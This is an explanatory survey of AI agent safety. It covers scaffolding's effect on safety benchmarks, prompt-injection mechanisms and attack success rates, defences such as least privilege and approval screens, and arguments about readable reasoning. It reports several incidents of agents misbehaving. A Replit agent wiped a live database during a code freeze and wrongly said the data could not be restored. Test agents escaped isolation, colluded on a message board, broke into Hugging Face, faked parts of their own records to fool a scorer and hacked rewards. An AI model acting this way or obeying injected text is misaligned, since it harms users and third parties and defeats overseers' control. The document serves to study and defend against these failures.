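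By late 2026, agents have become reliable enough to port or repair software overnight without supervision, provided they work in an isolated copy and can't tamper with the strong tests that check their work. Users can also leave them to write drafts and run searches when the results are quick to check, even if many attempts fail. Agents are still too unreliable to make payments, delete data or message customers unsupervised where an error would be serious and hard to reverse, and they have already caused real harm by acting outside their instructions. They also can't yet take over research whose value only an expert can judge, because checking whether the agent has succeeded may take the expert almost as long as doing the work.

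## Whether scaffolding changes how safely a model behaves

Most safety tests score a model's answer to a question, without a scaffold. An agent built on the same model could behave more or less safely than the model did in the test.

Scaffolding could change how safely a model behaves in several ways. A scaffold adds its own instructions, such as an order to check every answer for bias, which the model may take too far. It may change the form of a question, for example by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one. Splitting a job into sub-tasks can also hide the job's purpose. A model might refuse to find out where someone's former partner lives, yet look up a workplace, a gym timetable and a bus route in three separate calls. An agent can also cause harm through its actions without writing anything harmful, for example by copying a confidential file to a public folder.

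### Six models, with and without a scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same questions through a direct call and three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The scaffolds were ReAct, a critic chain that allowed one revision, and a form of map-reduce that splits up the question instead of a long document. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model wrote sub-questions, answered each in a separate "worker" call, and combined the results in a final call.

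The questions came from four tests:

- BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people. In half of the questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so.
- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test describes a user with certain views and asks for an opinion. The safe answer is the one that doesn't simply agree with the user.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one test, contain 375 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 125 unsafe ones. The model should answer the harmless prompts and refuse the unsafe ones.

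The table shows the percentage of safe answers with a direct call, then the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
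| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat an overall difference of less than 2 points as negligible. ReAct and the critic stayed within that limit, but map-reduce caused a drop of 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test. Even a share this small is consistent with a meaningful drop in safety. Each response counts as either safe or unsafe, so individual responses vary a great deal, and a 7-point drop with one of four set-ups accounts for only about half a percent of that variation.

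### How the answer options went missing

Map-reduce hurt performance most on TruthfulQA, where the share of truthful answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. To find out why, Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions came with lettered answer options, but only eight of the 423 prompts sent to workers contained any. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call, which had the options, had to match their answers to one of them.

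Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and the right option is that it passes through the body. A worker that receives only "How long does the stomach take to digest gum?" may reply with a plausible number of years, which makes the final call more likely to choose the wrong option.

Gringras then built a version that copies the options into every worker's prompt and ran it on 100 questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from BBQ. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

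| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, map-reduce lowered the number of safe answers by 173, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. Opus regained almost all of its lost safe answers and Llama regained none. The new prompt also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may have contributed to the improvement.

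LangChain's own map-reduce chain shows each worker the original question. In a small test on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, its score fell by 4 points, or two questions, compared with 28 points for the version in the main study. A developer therefore can't tell from the name "map-reduce" how much a scaffold will reduce safety.

### Multiple-choice and open questions

The form of a question changes safety scores even when no scaffold splits it up. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in two forms. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge test used as a comparison.

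| Test | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The gaps range from about 5 to 20 points, and on the sycophancy test they change which model comes first. GPT-5.2 scores higher on multiple-choice questions (57% to Opus's 42%), but Opus scores higher on open questions (75% to 60%). Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a program read off the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open ones.

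Half of the answers in this experiment came from a scaffold in which three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. The scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it, and on open questions they gave 837 with it and 843 without. The extra calls did little harm when every worker could see the full question.

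Models score higher on open-ended safety questions but lower when map-reduce removes the answer options. A likely reason is that map-reduce removes the options only for the workers. The final call still has to choose an option, using answers the workers wrote without knowing what the options were. The experiments do not separate this from other effects of splitting the question.

### What the averages hide

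On the sycophancy test, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points. The results for individual models were very different.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

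Opus went from the best score to the middle of the group. Llama improved more than any other model but still finished last. A company that looked only at the average would expect no change in either model.

One possible explanation is that some sub-questions repeat details about the user. When these sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, models gave the sycophantic answer 75% of the time, compared with 60% otherwise. Opus included such details for half the questions and Llama for a quarter. But DeepSeek included them most often, at 58%, and lost only about 4 points, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results and does not claim it shows a cause.

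The critic's effects on individual benchmarks were also larger than its small average effect. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points. On BBQ, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer, and raised it slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on the rest. BBQ has equal numbers of both, so the overall score fell by about 7.6 points.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions caused the problem. Gringras ran several chains with the same four calls but different wording. When the prompts pressed the models hard to look for bias, BBQ accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. In cases where the passage contained the answer, the models said they couldn't tell 32% of the time, up from 9%. Similar pressure to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points. Chains with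 mild wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points.

A scaffold can raise a model's safety score while making some of its behavior less safe. Map-reduce raised the combined score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points, partly because models answered more of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless prompts, for example, fell from 57% to 37%. But Llama's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. The test has three times as many harmless prompts as unsafe ones, so a model can raise its score by becoming more willing to answer everything. Gringras recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold separately, which these results support.

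### Limits of the comparison

The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with powerful tools. The scaffold gave the model only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text, and it called the model again only if the model used one of these tools. The model used a tool in 24% of the recorded runs. In the rest, Gringras was comparing two single model calls with slightly different instructions.

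The study also covers fairly mild harms, such as biased or flattering answers. The tests did not measure whether a scaffolded model would help with a cyberattack or deceive the people supervising it. Gringras expects that splitting up a harmful request could hide its purpose from the workers, but did not test this.

Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software that ran the tests and was also one of the models tested, so details such as the wording of prompts could suit it better than the others. Excluding Opus reduces the average loss with map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding does not depend on it. Gringras still calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

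### When the model can act

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that can send messages, run programs and change files. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport, each in four versions. The agents ran in a simple loop with imitation tools, so their actions had no real effects. The harm score measures how much of the task an agent completed, and a refusal normally scores zero. These are some of the results for requests made without any trick to get round the model's safety training.

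| Model | Requests refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

To test whether models refuse less when acting as agents, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks as similar requests that a chatbot could answer in text. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but 50% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models also refused less often as agents, by about 7 points each. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 44 requests, in which case each Claude gap would be three requests and GPT-4o's would be ten. The researchers suggest that developers may have focused their refusal training on chat. The chat and agent versions also asked for different things, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

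Small changes to the scaffold affected refusals too. Adding one sentence that told the model to explain its planned tool calls before acting raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 61.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2% to 93.2%. An option that forces the model to make a tool call lowered GPT-4o's rate to 40.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 83.7% to 63.3%. Andriushchenko and colleagues class this option as an attack, but many providers offer it as an ordinary setting.

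An agent can also cause harm when nobody asks it to. In *Agent-SafetyBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, and none scored above 60% for safety. They attribute the failures to agents lacking robustness and not recognising risks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, still uses this result, which describes models from 2024, to argue for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that an agent stays within set limits.

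### Newer models in a realistic workplace

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a real browser, command line and file system, with local copies of workplace websites and simulated colleagues to talk to. Each of the 356 tasks contains a risk. In one, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so.

Many agents got stuck before they reached the risky part of a task. Among the runs that did reach it, a GPT-4.1 judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% of those with Claude Sonnet 4 and in 51% to 73% of those with the other six models. A separate program checked whether the agent had caused a specific kind of damage, such as deleting a protected file.

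| Model | Unsafe, according to the judge | Damage found by the program | Stuck before the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

The judge rated GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 did damage much more often, as measured by the program. Claude Sonnet 4 also caused more damage than Sonnet 3.7. One likely reason is that older agents often tried something unsafe and failed, while newer ones are better at finishing what they start. If so, a model has to become more cautious as it becomes more capable just to keep the damage at the same level.

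The judge, GPT-4.1, also missed many unsafe runs. Two experts read 100 of GPT-4o's runs and marked 72% as unsafe, while GPT-4.1 marked 36%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds for these tasks. The rates don't estimate how often agents act unsafely in everyday use, because the researchers designed every task to contain a risk.

Agents did not reliably behave more safely when requests were harmless than when they were malicious. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the vulnerable runs with an openly malicious user and in 86% of those with a harmless request. Given a harmless request, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code because that was the easiest way to complete the task. Training a model to refuse malicious requests doesn't help much when the request is harmless and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out. Claude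 Sonnet 4 did much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on harmless requests, but worse on malicious ones.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) has since applied this kind of testing to frameworks that companies use, including LangChain, in 580 scenarios. It cites earlier studies, including Agent-SafetyBench, as evidence that models' safety does not improve as much as their capability.

### Why the results need not conflict

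Gringras found that two common scaffolds made almost no difference to safety on average, while Agent-SafetyBench and OpenAgentSafety found unsafe behaviour in about half or more of the risky cases. These findings are compatible because Gringras compared scaffolded models with direct calls, whereas the other two measured only how often scaffolded agents fail. Many of the agent tasks have no direct-call equivalent, because a model without tools can't take actions such as deleting a file.

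A model can behave poorly even when a scaffold barely changes its behavior. In Gringras's data, models resisted sycophancy only 33.8% of the time when called directly and 34.1% with ReAct.

The scaffolds also gave the models different opportunities to cause harm. A model with a calculator and a scratchpad can give a biased answer, but it can't email a customer's data to a stranger. Gringras's near-zero averages therefore apply to what models say when the scaffold leaves the question intact, while the agent tests apply to what models do with working tools. AgentHarm's paired requests come closest to comparing the two, and they show a gap of roughly 7 to 23 points between chat and action. But the models it tested date from 2024, so the gap may differ for current ones.

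### Searching for safer scaffolds

If scaffolds can make an agent less safe, a good one might make it safer. Rosser and Foerster used an evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly varies a set of scaffolds, tests them and keeps the best. Gringras reports that the search found multi-agent scaffolds with a "79.4% safety uplift", but gives no starting score. If the figure is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 90%, or from 10% to about 18%.

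The scaffold a search finds also depends on what the search rewards. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edits its own scaffold. Benchmark scores determine which version makes the next edits. The paper suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks and requiring each version to pass them before it can continue. However, if those tests were multiple choice, the search might find a scaffold that only changes the form of the questions, which moved scores by up to 20 points in Gringras's experiments.

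An agent that can rewrite its scaffold might delete the safety rules written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists this as a risk of its own method, along with the chance that the agent learns to get test answers without doing the task. The method therefore keeps its safeguards in code that the agent can't change. These include an isolated environment and a check that rejects edits to anything but the scaffold. The paper advises companies to do the same and to have the new code reviewed before they use it.

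## Harm from hostile text, errors and unauthorised actions

Suppose the housing association replaces its handbook chain with an agent that handles tenants' email and can read tenancy records, send messages and pay contractors. A stranger could email it instructions, and it might follow them. It could also misunderstand a genuine request and delete the wrong record. If a repair costs more than the agent is allowed to spend, it might look for a way round the limit. A filter for hostile email would not prevent the last two problems, so a designer has to consider each danger separately.

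### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake and colleagues, examined the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves text where an application will retrieve it instead of prompting the model directly. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

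The weakness comes from the way a scaffold builds a prompt. The scaffold joins the association's instructions and a tenant's email into one sequence, and both affect the model's output. Labels show where the email begins, and developers train models to ignore instructions that appear after such a label. But the labels are also tokens in the context window, and no code enforces the separation, so it depends on the model's training.

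Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, because programs pasted users' text into database commands. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said "there is only ever 'next token'".

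The NCSC prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. It expects the risk of prompt injection to remain whatever product a company buys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises that a system that can't tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model.

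The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. The housing agent reads strangers' email, has access to private records and can send messages. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" because it lets an attacker steal data. If the agent could reply only to a tenant's registered address, a stranger would find it much harder to steal the records.

### How often attacks succeed

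*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest public test in these sources, a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, and every model was vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. If participants had spread their attempts evenly across the models, even a 0.5% rate would mean about 100 successful attacks on one model.

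Newer models do better, but they differ widely. The figures below show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a test by the security company Gray Swan. They come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
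| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these figures about its own product and its competitors'. Gray Swan has since released its own tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in December 2026, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Anyone can download and run that model, so companies that do have to supply their own protection.

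An attacker can usually try more than once. Opus 5's rate on a single attempt was 0.2%, which would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 350 independent attempts. But attempts are not independent, as with repeated tries at the Game of 24, because in some situations every attack fails. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, a technology news site, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would give the attacker a 98% chance of success after 20 tries, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200.

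In that test, the model operated a graphical interface. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, but a single figure for "Opus 4.6" would have misled a buyer. Protection outside the model can matter just as much. VentureBeat later reported that attacks on a browser agent built on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them.

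The success rate of browser-based prompt injection fell to zero across 129 scenarios for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also change their methods once a defence works. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained a model to look for new attacks because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

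### When model output runs as code

An injection does more damage if the scaffold acts on whatever the model writes without checking it. An early LangChain component for maths questions, `LLMMathChain`, prompted the model to turn a question into a short Python program and then ran the program. Python can do far more than arithmetic, so someone who controlled the question could get the model to write code that read files or contacted other computers. The public vulnerability record CVE-2023-29374 lists the flaw in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131.

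LangChain fixed this by sending the model's output to a library that evaluates numerical expressions instead of running it as Python. The component could then no longer solve problems that need a full program. Scaffolds in general should treat model output with the same caution as text from an unknown user.

### A deleted database

The best-known case of lost data involved no attack on the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

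The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

Lemkin's freeze was only text in the context window, where other text the agent had read could outweigh it. The agent's database account could still delete records. If Replit had withdrawn that permission during the freeze, the same mistaken command would have produced an error message. The agent's wrong advice about recovery is a separate problem. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on how to repair it.

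### From ChaosGPT to Hugging Face

In 2023, a user told ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted about them on Twitter and tried to recruit another agent, which refused. It could achieve little because the model was weak and its tools were limited to web searches, files and a social media account.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents the goal of passing ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, without the safeguards it gives customers. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they reached some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity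 tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

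The agents on the board were a very unrepresentative sample. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with a larger budget for reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

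### What the agents wanted

METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, but they describe the immediate aim of the attack on Hugging Face differently. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had already worked out the answers the test expected, but believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it.

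METR's version better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented the check they expected, so METR thinks the answers would have passed. METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR's counts are therefore less certain than its account of what the agents were trying to do.

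According to METR's reading of the agents' reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. This contradicts the earlier suggestion in Fortune (July 2026) that the models may not have thought they were cheating. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% managed to fake small parts of it, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than the people at OpenAI.

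Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during one training run. Cheating rates still vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

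Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, for example, agents in training started leaving one another messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.

The scaffold also seems to have mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with a production scaffold and its instructions. That would be a far larger effect than any in Gringras's study of scaffolds and safety. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and it is unclear from "could" how often the drop is that large. Even after a hundredfold drop,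 a few agents among tens of thousands might still attack outside systems, and a few were enough to start the July incident, which hundreds joined.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations.

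### Limits outside the model

The most dependable protections work even if the model misbehaves. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions its job requires. The housing agent could have an account that reads one tenant's record at a time and can't delete anything. A successful injection could then expose one tenant's record but not all of them. But someone has to work out the right permissions in advance, and the agent will fail at unexpected but legitimate jobs, such as merging two records for the same person.

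Isolation puts the agent in an environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. It suits programming, where the agent can work on a copy and a person can inspect the result, but not an email assistant, which has to deal with the outside world. Even programming agents usually need to download software, and OpenAI's agents got out through the service that provided it. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers for each danger. If three barriers each failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand, but a stolen administrator's password that opens all three would undo that advantage.

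Tight isolation can also make a task impossible, and OpenAI's agents were most likely to misbehave when their task was impossible. On 8 May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it couldn't open, so it tried to break through its isolation and get them from the internet. A designer could make this less likely by checking that tasks are possible and by accepting "I can't do this with the access I have" as a successful outcome. Accepting that answer would probably lead some agents to give up on tasks they could have finished.

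Mistakes do less harm if people can reverse them. A scaffold can move deleted files to a holding area, save every version of a document and delay outgoing email by ten minutes. The delay slows email conversations, and the stored copies take up space. Backups also have to be kept where the agent can't reach them, or one bad command could destroy both the data and its copy. These measures don't help once private information has leaked, so they protect better against an agent's errors than against data theft.

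Limits can restrict how much money an agent spends and how much computation it uses. If the housing agent can pay at most £200 per repair, it can't lose £5,000 on one false invoice, but it could still pay 25 false invoices of £200. It therefore also needs a daily limit, which will delay genuine repairs after a storm. A cap on computation would have given OpenAI's agents less time to look for ways out.

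Monitoring works only if something stops the agent in time. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for another two hours until people intervened. An automatic stop would have been faster, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

### Separating untrusted text from decisions

The housing association could divide the work between two model calls. The first reads the tenant's email but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fixed choices, such as the type of fault and how urgent it is. The second has the tools but receives only the form. A hostile email could still lead to a false report of a leak, but it couldn't pass on an instruction to send out the tenancy records unless the form also had a free-text box, such as "other comments".

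Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, a more general version of this idea. It labels data by source and uses ordinary code to block actions that untrusted data should not influence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* contrasts this approach with softer methods, such as marking untrusted text so that the model is less likely to obey it.

Strict controls make an agent less flexible. If a tenant writes, "The plumber's new number is in the attached letter, please ring him," a strict system can't act on the letter, though a human assistant readily would. According to The Record, the NCSC has noted one proposed defence against injection whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Such limits may be acceptable for an agent that pays bills, but they would make a general research assistant almost useless, because most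 of its job is reading unfamiliar text and deciding what to do next.

### Asking a person first

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as people get used to clicking "yes". In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied how people installed apps on Android phones, which at the time displayed a list of permissions for the user to accept. Only 17% of participants paid attention to it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure doesn't show how many users read, but people learn to stop reading after a long run of harmless ones. AutoGPT had an option to approve the next ten commands at once, without reading them.

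Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and each takes ten seconds to check. A reviewer would spend almost three hours to catch one harmful request, and would have to stay equally alert throughout. Few people can do this, and hardly anyone would think the agent was still saving them time.

A second model can check requests without the boredom that affects human reviewers. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines tool calls that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. When OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The test was preliminary and used past events, in which the agents had not been trying to get past that reviewer. The extra calls also add cost and delay, and hostile text that fools the agent may also fool a reviewer that reads it.

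People are more likely to read approval requests that are rare and clearly important. The housing agent could look up records, draft replies and pay familiar contractors within its limits without asking. It would need approval only to pay a new account or change a tenancy. Ordinary code should fill in the approval screen with the actual recipient and amount, because a summary written by the model could repeat a lie from the email. Even then, a tenant with a burst pipe on a Saturday night may have to wait for someone at the association to approve the request.

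## Whether readable reasoning makes agents safer

A reviewer can stop a bad action more easily if the agent has written down what it plans to do and why. AutoGPT wrote its reasoning and a plan before every command, and in 2023 several writers argued that this openness made such agents much safer than other kinds of AI. Their argument depends largely on whether the written plan produces the action.

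### The case for language agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that readable reasoning makes agents safer in an essay for a 2023 contest on AI risk. They define a language agent as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in files. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters ran on GPT-3.5. The program recorded what each character observed, and the model used the most important memories to plan the character's next day. When a character named Sam Moore spent a day asking people to vote for him, anyone could read in the files that he was running in a local election.

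According to the essay, such agents avoid three problems of AI systems trained with rewards. One is that designers often reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent could receive the instruction in English, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

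An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent with the written goal of opening chests could work out that spare keys are useless.

The remaining problem is opacity. A neural network's goals can't be read from its weights, but a language agent keeps its goals in files that anyone can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model itself stays opaque, and compare it to a human brain, since we can explain people's actions by their reasons without understanding their neurons.

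They then estimated how much this reduces the chance that humanity permanently loses control to an artificial general intelligence. They started with a set of probabilities from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
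| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions are illustrations, and no experiment supports their size. The essay describes the overall effect as roughly tenfold, although its two examples give about 200-fold and fivefold. Both reductions also assume that the agent's written goals and plans determine what it does. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, and Carlsmith's figures apply unchanged when it is, the overall risk is about 2%, even if the 200-fold reduction holds otherwise.

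Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini originally wrote that language agents have beliefs and desires. In a later version, forthcoming in *AI & Society* as *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they write that the agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs". The weaker claim is enough for their argument if the agents' written goals reliably predict their behaviour.

### Writing safety into the goal

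Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, reached a similar view within weeks of AutoGPT's release. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd pointed out that these agents both take their goals and reason in English. A user could therefore add a goal such as avoiding harm, and the model would weigh it against the practical task.

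Herd developed the idea in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. The scaffold would return the safety goals to the context window often enough that they keep influencing the agent. It would also ask a person to review any plan that might violate those goals or put the agent beyond human control. Herd's most practical argument is that developers who care mainly about a working product might adopt this approach, because they already have to keep an agent on task and most of the same mechanisms would keep it to its safety goals.

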